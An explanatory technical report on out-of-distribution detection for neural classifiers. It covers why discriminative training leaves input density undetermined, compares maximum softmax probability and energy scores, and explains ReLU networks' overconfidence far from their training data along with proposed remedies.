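# Discriminative training, joint-distribution models and out-of-distribution scores

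## What does a classifier learn, and what is an out-of-distribution score?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than its training data. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will also return "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of a lorry, because those are its only possible answers, and it may give its answer a high probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should pass difficult cases to a person.

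Some researchers think an ordinary classifier's outputs carry enough signal to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Others think a detector needs a model of how probable each input is, which ordinary classifier training does not provide.

### Joint distribution, input density and class posterior

Suppose a training set holds 100 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that there are only three kinds of input: photographs taken indoors, in a garden or on a beach.

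| Kind of input | Cat | Dog | Total | Input density | Class posterior for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Garden | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Beach | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 | 1.00 | |

The joint distribution p(x,y) is the probability of an input and its label together. Here it consists of the six inner cells, each divided by 100, so that p(beach, dog) = 0.08. The input density p(x) is the probability of the input whatever its label, which is the row total divided by 100. The class posterior p(y|x) is the probability of each label once the input is given, or the share of that label within its row. Multiplying the last two gives back the first: for dogs on beaches, 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The same holds in every cell, and in general

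p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x).

Garden photographs are five times as common as beach photographs, but both have the same class posterior, so the last column alone doesn't show which kind is rare.

Nobody can fill in such a table for real photographs, because each input is a list of thousands of pixel values and almost no list occurs twice. For these inputs, p(x) is a probability density, meaning a probability per unit of volume, and a model has to estimate it from examples.

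### Two ways to build a classifier

Discriminative training fits only the class posterior. A generative classifier fits p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each label, and p(y), the frequency of each label, then obtains the class posterior by Bayes' rule. For a beach photograph in the table, the dog term is p(dog) × p(beach|dog) = 0.58 × 8/58 = 0.08, and the cat term is 0.42 × 2/42 = 0.02. Dividing 0.08 by the sum of the two terms, 0.10, gives 0.80, the posterior already in the table. That sum is p(beach), the input density, which the generative classifier computes in order to get the posterior.

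Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) gives the standard account of what this is worth. The joint distribution is the most complete probabilistic description of the problem, and it yields p(x), which can help to find new data points that have low probability under the model and for which its predictions may therefore be poor. It is also the most demanding thing to estimate, since inputs with many dimensions may require a large training set. For someone who only wants classification decisions, Bishop calls the effort "wasteful". He illustrates this with two classes along a single axis, where the density of one class has two humps and the hump further from the other class has no effect on the posterior. A generative classifier spends data and computation on modelling that hump and decides no better for it. For novelty detection the hump does matter,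 because a detector that missed it would treat perfectly ordinary members of the class as strange. (How much accuracy the joint model costs in practice is an empirical matter.)

Most neural-network classifiers are discriminative. For each input the network outputs one real number per label, and these numbers are the logits, f₁ to f_K for K labels. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

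p(y=k|x) = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

With logits of 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", the exponentials are about 2.72 and 20.09, and the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. The cross-entropy loss on a training example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: 0.13 if the photograph shows a dog, 2.13 if it shows a cat. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, which raises p(y|x) for the labels in the data. The loss does not include p(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the exponential grows fast, so a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a lot. The network therefore rarely spreads probability evenly over the labels, even for inputs that belong to none of them.

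### Scoring an input by its density

An OOD input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. For the cat-and-dog network, researchers would call a photograph of a fox near-OOD, because it closely resembles the training data, and television static far-OOD. An OOD score is a number that a detector computes from the input and compares with a threshold. In what follows, a high score means the input is familiar, so the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags those that score below it.

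The obvious candidate for such a score is p(x), and the usual reference for it is Bishop (1994), *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. In industrial applications, it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop named novel inputs as an important potential source of error. He studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output, and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the detection rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood, where inputs with low density are classed as novel. They report that a model Bishop fitted to four classes detected data from a fifth.

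They caution that the success may have been a coincidence or may have depended on the low dimension of the data, which were vectors of only 16 features. Even a tiny colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) raises a similar doubt about Bishop's density estimator, a sum of radial basis functions (bumps centred on points in the input space), because such methods typically do not scale to the data used in deep learning.

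At about the same time, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* linked the problem to how classifiers are built. Discriminative models, he wrote, have "no built-in mechanism" for detecting data unlike their training data. Generative models are well suited to detecting it, but they can use data less efficiently and typically scale poorly as inputs gain dimensions. Smyth therefore used both to monitor faults on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, part of the network that tracks planetary spacecraft. A small neural network used 12 features of the sensor signals to distinguish normal operation from three known faults. Smyth also fitted a density, a mixture of ten Gaussians, to the two features he judged most sensitive to change, and added an "unknown" state with a flat density over a bounded range. He then used Bayes' rule to divide the probability between the known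 states and the unknown one.

In the test run Smyth introduced the first fault after 15 minutes. The hybrid reported the unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes, which looked like a false alarm until he inspected the sensor data and found large transients of unknown origin. The network without a density model also stopped reporting "normal" then, but it classified the transients as one of the faults it had trained on. The density model alone was about as good as the hybrid at detecting unknown states but significantly worse at telling the known ones apart. In further tests Smyth left known faults out of the network's training, and the hybrid classified them as unknown every time. The tests used one antenna and Smyth reports no error rates, so they demonstrate the method more than they measure its accuracy. In the hybrid, the discriminative part chooses among known labels and the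 density is used to judge whether any of them should apply, a division that later work keeps returning to.

The threshold on density predates both men's work. Smyth cites a 1977 statistics paper by Aitchison, Habbema and Kay for it, and remarks that choosing the threshold is itself a problem.

### Measuring a score: AUROC and FPR95

The right threshold depends on the use, so researchers usually compare OOD scores using measures that don't require choosing a threshold by hand. A made-up example has ten scores, five from familiar inputs and five from OOD inputs.

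| Source of the input | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.96, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five familiar and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs. The familiar inputs at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five OOD inputs. Those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than the four OOD inputs other than the one at 0.96, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The familiar input scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

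FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", with "familiar" as the positive class. With only five familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold falls to 0.60. The detector then also accepts three of the five OOD inputs, those at 0.96, 0.80 and 0.70, and FPR95 is 60%.

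A change in one score can affect the two measures quite differently. If the familiar input at 0.60 had scored 0.85, AUROC would rise only from 0.80 to 0.88, while FPR95 would drop from 60% to 20%. This is because AUROC averages over all pairs, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs, which are often where a deployed system has trouble.

Neither measure reflects how common OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every OOD input, whatever its AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore report AUROC alongside the area under the precision-recall curve, which does change with the proportion of inputs that are OOD.

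### The maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline score that needs no density model or further training. It is the largest softmax output, which is the probability of the predicted class, and is usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For the logits of 1 and 3 above, the MSP is 0.88.

They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of scenes from another dataset as OOD inputs. MSP separated the CIFAR-10 images from the scenes with an AUROC of 95%. A second experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random Gaussian noise as the OOD input. The digit classifier gave its predicted class an average probability of 91% on noise, which is far too high as a measure of confidence. The AUROC was still 90%, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, and real digits usually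 scored higher than noise.

The ranking gets worse as the OOD inputs resemble the training data more. For a neural part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

Bishop's textbook uses the same number in its "reject option", which declines to classify an input when the largest class posterior is at or below a threshold. Its purpose is to set aside ambiguous inputs, which lie where the known classes overlap, and an ambiguous input need not be unfamiliar. In the table of cats and dogs, the largest posterior is 0.75 indoors and 0.80 in the other two rows. A threshold of 0.78 would reject the indoor photographs, 40 in every 100, and accept the rare beach ones. So the definition of MSP does not guarantee that it will pick out unfamiliar inputs, and the case for it rests on how trained networks behave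 in practice.

Opinions of MSP differ. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", calls MSP a baseline that is still "nontrivial to surpass", and concludes that models of p(x) are not necessarily needed. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from a company research lab, also treats MSP as the common baseline but cites 2016 experiments by Bendale and Boult as evidence that it does not work very well. Both judgements can be right. The made-up scores above comfortably beat guessing at 0.80, but a detector that used them would still let in three out of five OOD inputs if it had to accept nearly all the familiar ones.

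### Flagging an input and classifying it correctly

When data change, people may want a warning that the input is unfamiliar or a correct label despite the change, and they often confuse the two. Researchers measure the second as accuracy under distribution shift. For the fox, only the warning makes sense, since neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct. A cat photographed in fog is still a cat, so even if the network was trained without foggy pictures, its user may well prefer the correct label to a warning.

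Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments include both situations. They trained text classifiers on some news subjects and tested them on subjects they had left out, so no correct label was available. They also trained a classifier to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, and used consumer product reviews as one of the OOD sets. Product reviews are also positive or negative, so the classifier could still label them correctly. MSP distinguished the product reviews from the film reviews with an AUROC of 95%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the classifier labelled the product reviews correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied error prediction separately, on test data from the training distribution.

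Accurate classification and OOD detection can conflict. If a network's internal activations for a foggy image of a cat match those for a clear one, the network will classify the foggy image correctly, but any score computed from those activations will fail to flag the fog. Whether that is a failure depends on what the user wanted. AUROC cannot be used to decide this, because it takes the split into familiar and OOD inputs as given.

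## Why does training on p(y|x) leave the input density undetermined?

The cross-entropy loss does not include p(x), and even a network that learns the class posterior perfectly need not learn the input density. A small example with a known density shows this.

### What an exact posterior leaves out

Suppose that each input is a single number x and that two classes are equally common. Inputs of class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, or N(−1,1) for short, and inputs of class 1 follow N(1,1). Up to a shared constant, the density of class 1 is exp(−(x−1)²/2), which expands to exp(−x²/2 + x − 1/2). The density of class 0 expands to exp(−x²/2 − x − 1/2). With equally common classes, Bayes' rule needs only the ratio of the two. The x-squared term is the same in both classes, so it cancels, and so does the 1/2. What remains is exp(2x), which gives

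p(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)),

the logistic function of 2x. The x-squared term is what makes the density fall off far from the classes, and the posterior has lost it.

| x | MSP | Input density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 0.9999999 | 0.000000000005 |

A training set of a million inputs has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing one above 8, yet confidence there is almost 1. For these two classes, density steadily falls and MSP steadily rises as x moves away from 0 in either direction, so MSP ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of their density. If the OOD inputs all lay beyond 8, MSP's AUROC would be practically zero. More data or better training couldn't help, because the posterior in the table is already exact.

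The posterior doesn't narrow down the input density. For two equally common normal classes with means −m and m and a shared variance v, the posterior is the logistic function of (2m/v)x. The narrow pair above has m = 1 and v = 1. A wide pair with m = 4 and v = 4 has the same ratio, and so the same posterior at every x, which means the posterior alone can't identify which pair produced the data. But under the wide pair, the density at x = 8 is 0.013, half its value at 0, so an input of 8 is not unusual.

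With the wide pair, MSP is low near 0, where the density dips to 0.027 between two peaks of 0.10. An exact posterior can therefore reveal unusual inputs between the known classes, but for either pair it misses those beyond them.

### The likelihood has two terms

Taking logarithms of p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) gives

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

Generative training maximises the sum of log p(y|x) and log p(x) over the training data, while discriminative training maximises only log p(y|x). How much omitting log p(x) matters depends on whether the two terms share parameters. In a model made of two normal classes with unknown m and v, both terms depend on both parameters. Fitting the joint distribution gives estimates of m and v, but fitting only the posterior gives an estimate of their ratio m/v and leaves their individual values undetermined.

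Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, a one-page note, objects to describing this as two ways of training one model. A probabilistic model has one likelihood, he argues, and therefore one correct way to train it. When people drop log p(x) they have changed the model. To make the change explicit he gives the model a second set of parameters, θ′, of the same type as the original set θ but independent of it:

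q(x,y|θ,θ′) = p(y|x,θ) p(x|θ′).

Here θ controls the posterior and θ′ controls the density. Maximising the full joint likelihood of this larger model is now legitimate, and it splits into two separate problems because no parameter appears in both factors. The best θ is the one discriminative training would have found, and the best θ′ is the one that fits the inputs with their labels summed out. In the example, a user could set θ to the narrow pair and θ′ to the wide pair without contradiction.

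An ordinary neural classifier has parameters θ for p(y|x) but no parameters θ′ for p(x). It can be seen as a joint model in which only p(y|x) has been fitted.

Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, used the idea to build models between the two extremes, and Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, give the details. They tie the two sets of parameters together with a prior, a distribution over parameter values that a modeller chooses before seeing data:

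p(θ,θ′) ∝ p(θ) p(θ′) exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2σ²).

The exponential term penalises any distance between θ and θ′, and σ sets how severely. As σ shrinks to 0, θ and θ′ have to be equal, which restores the generative model. The penalty disappears as σ grows without limit, leaving the discriminative model. To get a parameter that runs from 0 to 1, Bishop and Lasserre set σ = (α/(1−α))², so that α = 0 is fully generative and α = 1 fully discriminative. Earlier hybrids took a weighted average of the two log-likelihoods, which also interpolates between the models but does not correspond to maximising the likelihood of any well-defined model.

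The generative and discriminative models differ most clearly in how they treat unlabelled inputs. An unlabelled photograph is evidence only about p(x). In the generative model it contributes a factor p(x|θ) to the likelihood and so shifts θ. Bishop and Lasserre show that in the discriminative model it drops out of the objective for θ. A million unlabelled photographs of cats and dogs would show which kinds of scene are common, but they would not change a cross-entropy classifier. With a moderate σ, the unlabelled inputs adjust θ′, which in turn shifts θ.

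Bishop and Lasserre tried this on points in a plane. Each of two classes had 200 training points in a horizontally stretched cloud, with only two points per class labelled. They modelled each class with a circular Gaussian, which cannot represent the stretching. Over ten runs, accuracy was best at intermediate values of α. The generative extreme used all the points, but its wrong assumption about shape produced a boundary at right angles to the correct one. The discriminative extreme used only the four labelled points. If the clouds had been circular, the generative model would not have had this problem. As Minka also points out, discriminative training helps only when the model is wrong about the data. The experiment measured classification, not OOD detection, so it is relevant here only for showing where information about p(x) can enter.

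### Adding the same number to every logit

In a neural network, the missing information is in the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. If the network adds a number c to each logit f_k, the softmax numerator becomes exp(f_k + c) = exp(c) exp(f_k), every term in the denominator gains the same factor exp(c), and the factor cancels. For example, the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The log of the sum of the exponentials (log-sum-exp) is 2.13 for the first pair and 12.13 for the second.

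The number c can differ between inputs, so it is a function c(x). Let L(x) be a network's log-sum-exp and g(x) any function. Adding c(x) = g(x) − L(x) to every logit changes the log-sum-exp to g(x) but leaves the posterior unchanged at every input, so the cross-entropy loss is also unchanged on any dataset. Two networks can therefore have the same loss even if one's log-sum-exp equals the log density of the data and the other's ranks all inputs in reverse order of density.

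Both cases occur with the narrow pair of classes. Each row below gives the exact posterior.

| Logits for class 1 and class 0 | Log-sum-exp at x = 0 | Log-sum-exp at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| x and −x | 0.69 | 8.00 |
| −x²/2 + x and −x²/2 − x | 0.69 | −24.00 |

When the logits include −x²/2, the term that cancelled, their log-sum-exp equals the true log density plus 2.11 at every x. A linear classifier would learn the simpler logits x and −x, whose log-sum-exp rises as the density falls.

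Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, call this freedom the "extra degree of freedom" in the logits. They propose using it to train the log-sum-exp as a density alongside the usual loss. Ordinary classifier training uses only the usual loss, and the dispute about the energy score is over what the log-sum-exp means in that case.

### Does the energy score measure density?

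*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the log-sum-exp of an ordinary classifier's logits as an OOD score. The paper defines the energy E(x) as minus the log-sum-exp, so familiar inputs should have low energy. This report uses −E(x) as the energy score so that familiar inputs should score high. The score requires no extra computation, since any trained classifier already outputs the logits.

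Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is aligned with the density of the inputs. Their argument starts from an energy-based model, which defines a density from an energy function by p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z for images, but it is the same for every input, so −E(x) ranks inputs in the same order as log p(x).

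"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares the energy score with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. The paper argues that both quantities tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other discards useful signal. In its example, a WideResNet, a convolutional image network, is trained on CIFAR-10. It gives a CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an image from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, 0.99. These confidences are almost impossible to tell apart, but the images' energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

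Replacing MSP with the energy score cut the CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. With CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the reduction was smaller, from 80.41% to 73.60%. Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose by only about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. On SVHN, the source of the example, it fell from 91.89% to 90.96%. The gain in FPR95 is large and useful, but it reflects an improvement at one threshold more than a better overall ordering of inputs.

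The weak point in the derivation is that p(x) is the density defined by the logits, and the algebra does not show that it resembles the density of the training data. The formula exp(−E(x))/Z turns an energy function into a density whenever Z is finite, whether the network is trained or has random weights. The logits x and −x above classify perfectly, but their Z is infinite, so they define no density.

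Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, state the objection as a theorem: the energy does not necessarily reflect −log p(x). Their proof uses the shift. Start with logits whose exponentials do equal the joint density p(x,y), and multiply each exponential by some function φ(x), which amounts to adding log φ(x) to every logit. The posterior is unchanged because φ(x) cancels, and the energy is now −log[p(x)φ(x)]. Since the loss cannot distinguish one φ from another, nothing in it makes φ constant. Yixuan Li is an author of both papers, so the correction comes partly from the source of the original claim. (Burapacheep and Li go on to propose a score that does equal a log density, though of a classifier's features and under assumptions about their shape.)

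Reviewers had come close to the same objection four years earlier. In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), one reviewer asked for a synthetic experiment to validate the density claim. Another pointed out that Grathwohl and colleagues' log p(x) differs from an energy score only by a constant, yet had detected OOD inputs much less well than MSP did on the same model. The reviewer asked why energy did so much better in the new paper. This was a good question, since a score that works because it is a density should work even better in a network trained to make it one. The reviewer later wrote that the reply had addressed the question, and raised the paper's rating.

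The theorem shows what could happen, but not what the energy score of a trained network actually consists of. We can work that out fairly specifically from the gradients of the loss.

### What training does to the final layer

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit f_k is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class, where p_k is the softmax probability. In the example with logits of 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", a photograph of a dog gives derivatives of 0.12 for "cat" and −0.12 for "dog". The derivatives sum to zero for any number of classes, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the 1 is subtracted only for the correct class. Each training step therefore pushes the correct logit up by as much as it pushes all the others down combined, so there is no push on the average of all the logits.

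A typical final layer computes each logit as f_k = w_k·h + b_k, where h is the vector of features and w_k and b_k are the weights and bias of class k. The gradient for w_k is the derivative above times h, so the gradients of all the w_k also sum to zero. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average of the weight vectors therefore stays at its random initial value, unless weight decay, a common penalty, shrinks it towards zero. With optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, the updates no longer sum exactly to zero. The mean logit can still drift as the features change, but the loss does not favour any particular direction. A shift c(x) changes this mean, so a density would have to be stored there.

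A short calculation shows what the energy score contains instead. By the definition of the softmax, the log-sum-exp equals f_k − log p_k for every class k. Averaging over all K classes gives

energy score = mean logit − (1/K) Σₖ log p_k.

If the mean logit is roughly constant across inputs, the energy score depends only on the class posterior, through the average of −log p_k. This average depends heavily on how small the losing classes' probabilities are, so it keeps growing after MSP, which uses only the winning class's probability, has saturated near 1. With two classes and a mean logit of zero, both scores increase with the gap between the logits, so they rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. With more classes, their rankings can differ.

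In practice the energy score mostly tracks the size of the logits. It is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes. When one class has nearly all the probability, the score and the largest logit are almost equal. The numbers that Liu and colleagues report imply that the largest logits in their example were about 11.2 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.1 for the house number, so the energies differ mainly because these logits differ. Their argument that MSP subtracts something useful still holds, because the overall size of the logits, which MSP subtracts, could be informative even if it does not measure density.

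We can also expect large scores on training data, because training pushes the correct logit up and the rest down. This spreads the logits apart, and when their mean is fixed, the log-sum-exp is smallest if they are all equal and grows as they spread. Burapacheep and Li make a similar argument for their own loss, where the correct class dominates the sum, so raising its term raises the score of the training inputs. But nothing in the loss keeps the score low elsewhere. For example, with logits of x and −x, the spread is widest in the far tails, where there is no data.

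### Rankings that change with the network

If the energy score were a density of the training data, the logits below the largest would always have to count in an input's favour, since they add positive terms to the sum. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whether they should count for or against the input depends on the network. The paper compares three scores. MaxLogit is the largest logit alone, the energy score adds a contribution from the remaining logits, and the logarithm of MSP subtracts a contribution from them. The paper evaluates all three on six networks that classify the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and averages FPR95 over six OOD datasets.

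| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 45.2% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Eva | 40.9% | 36.6% | 34.8% |

Each of the three scores is best on at least one network. The energy score is best on MobileNetV3 and Eva but worst on ResNet-50d and EfficientNetV2. Averaged over the six networks, MaxLogit has the lowest FPR95, at 54.5%, and MSP has the highest AUROC, at 82.1%.

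Shijo and colleagues sorted each input's logits by size and tested each rank separately. Some lower-ranked logits separated familiar from OOD inputs as well as the largest did, but these ranks differed between networks. They therefore chose the useful ranks and their signs for each network, using artificial OOD examples built from its training data. This lowered the average FPR95 to 47.8%. The need for such tuning is evidence against a single density-based formula that suits every classifier.

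A comparison with Burapacheep and Li's experiments supports the same conclusion. They used a ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-50d, also with ImageNet as the familiar data. On three far-OOD datasets, the energy score had a much lower average FPR95 than MSP (38.4% against 51.5%), but on a near-OOD dataset it had a higher one (60.6% against 56.9%). The two groups used partly different OOD data, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the density of ImageNet photographs does not depend on the classifier. If the energy score estimated that density well, switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-50d should not turn a 13-point advantage over MSP into an 8-point deficit.

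Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, find that the energy score also reflects differences between classes. Some classes receive systematically larger logits than others on familiar data, whatever the image shows, so an input that resembles one of these classes gets a high energy score partly for that reason. Their detector subtracts each class's average logit, estimated on familiar validation images, before computing the log-sum-exp, and combines the result with two other signals. They also tested 15 existing detectors on four ImageNet networks with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to change the classifier's output. Several strong detectors performed close to chance on at least one network, though not all on the same one. Adversarial images target the classifier directly, so this test is harsher than one with unfamiliar photographs and provides weaker evidence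 about ordinary OOD inputs.

None of these results alone refutes the density interpretation, because even an accurate density might be a poor detector. But they weaken the practical case for it, because the original argument was that alignment with density makes the energy score better than MSP, and on many networks it isn't better.

### What the argument does not show

The shift argument shows that the loss allows any relation between the energy score and density. Many functions have the same loss, but the architecture limits which of them a network can easily represent, and the starting weights, weight decay and gradient descent favour some over others. Any of these factors could happen to make logits smaller on unfamiliar inputs, so the energy score may still work well in a trained network.

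The input density does not appear in the loss on a single example, but it affects training indirectly by determining how often each kind of example occurs. In the table of cats and dogs, garden photographs have half the weight in the average loss and beach photographs a tenth. Where inputs are rare enough, the loss hardly constrains the network's output, which can be far from the true posterior.

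Such departures can help detection. In the narrow pair of classes again, if a network's features are bumps centred on the training data that fade to zero far away, all the features are close to zero at x = 8. With equal biases, the two logits are then nearly equal and MSP is about 0.5. This is a very poor estimate of the posterior, whose true value is 0.9999999, but it is right as an OOD score because it flags an input that the training distribution almost never produces. The argument from the exact posterior applies to networks that extrapolate correctly, and a real network may detect unfamiliar inputs because it extrapolates incorrectly.

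## What do trained classifiers do with inputs unlike their training data?

Trained networks fail to flag unfamiliar inputs for two main reasons. Their confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data, and their features can lose the information that made the input unusual. Softmax scores still distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than chance on most image benchmarks, often by a wide margin, because unfamiliar images tend to lack the patterns that produce high confidence.

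### Confidence far from the data

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values. Convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this property.

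*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks become overconfident far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and in each region its logits are Vx + a, where V has one row per class. If no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost any input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 such that the network gives some class a probability of at least 1 − ε at αx. As α grows, the probability of that class tends to 1.

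The proof follows the ray of points αx outwards from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot come back to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one for good. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes j and k is

α(v_j − v_k)·x + (a_j − a_k),

where v_j and v_k are rows of V. This gap grows linearly with α unless v_j·x and v_k·x are exactly equal, which happens only in a negligible set of directions. The class with the largest v·x therefore ends up ahead of every other class by a margin that keeps growing, and the softmax turns that margin into near-certainty.

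A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 3), and let the logits be h₁ for "cat" and 2h₂ for "dog". The outputs along the ray of points (α, α) are as follows.

| α | Cat logit | Dog logit | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Cat | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Cat | 0.95 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | Dog | 0.98 |
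| 20 | 20 | 34 | Dog | 0.9999992 |

Confidence drops to 0.50 partway along the ray, so low confidence at one distance doesn't guarantee low confidence farther out. The same network also has a region that the condition on V excludes. Where x₁ is negative and x₂ is below 3, both hidden units output zero, so the two rows of V are identical and confidence stays at 0.50 however far the ray goes. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever have such a region, and they leave open how training could enforce one.

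Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to soften a softmax, doesn't help because the gap still grows without limit. But Hein and colleagues also prove that the bump-based network described earlier becomes uncertain far from its training points, even though it is trained with the same cross-entropy loss. So this failure comes from how ReLU networks extrapolate, and discriminative training alone doesn't guarantee it.

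It is less clear how much the theorem matters for images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and no image can be arbitrarily far along a ray. Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying random noise images by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, but when the researchers forced them back into the valid range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence. These images are very odd, however, since multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and capping the pixel values at 1 sets about 88% of them to the maximum. The experiment proves that some valid images receive unjustified confidence, but it provides little evidence about how often a camera would produce one.

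### Training the confidence down

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues add noise images to the training set, with a second loss on those images that is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. In a stronger version, the training procedure searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the variant that gives the network the highest confidence, and trains on that. The table gives the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 network, using MSP as the score. "Adversarial noise" means noise that the researchers altered to raise the network's confidence.

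| OOD inputs | Ordinary training | Noise | Noise with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

The remedy did not reduce accuracy here, since test error was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with the search. It also worked well on house numbers, which look nothing like the noise, but did nothing for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. Networks trained this way still become overconfident when their inputs are scaled up enough. The median scaling factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and did not change for one trained on CIFAR-100.

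Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024; first released in 2023) change the architecture instead in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for OOD inputs. The logits of the original classes are linear in the features h, but the extra class's logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with strictly positive weights, plus a bias. As the features grow along a ray, the squared terms eventually outgrow the linear ones.

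In the two-unit network above, suppose the extra logit is 0.1(h₁² + h₂²) − 5. At α = 1 it is −4.9 and hardly affects the prediction. At α = 10 it is 9.9, still below the dog logit of 14, and the network still gives "dog" a probability of 97%. At α = 20 it is 63.9, above the dog logit of 34, so the network flags the input.

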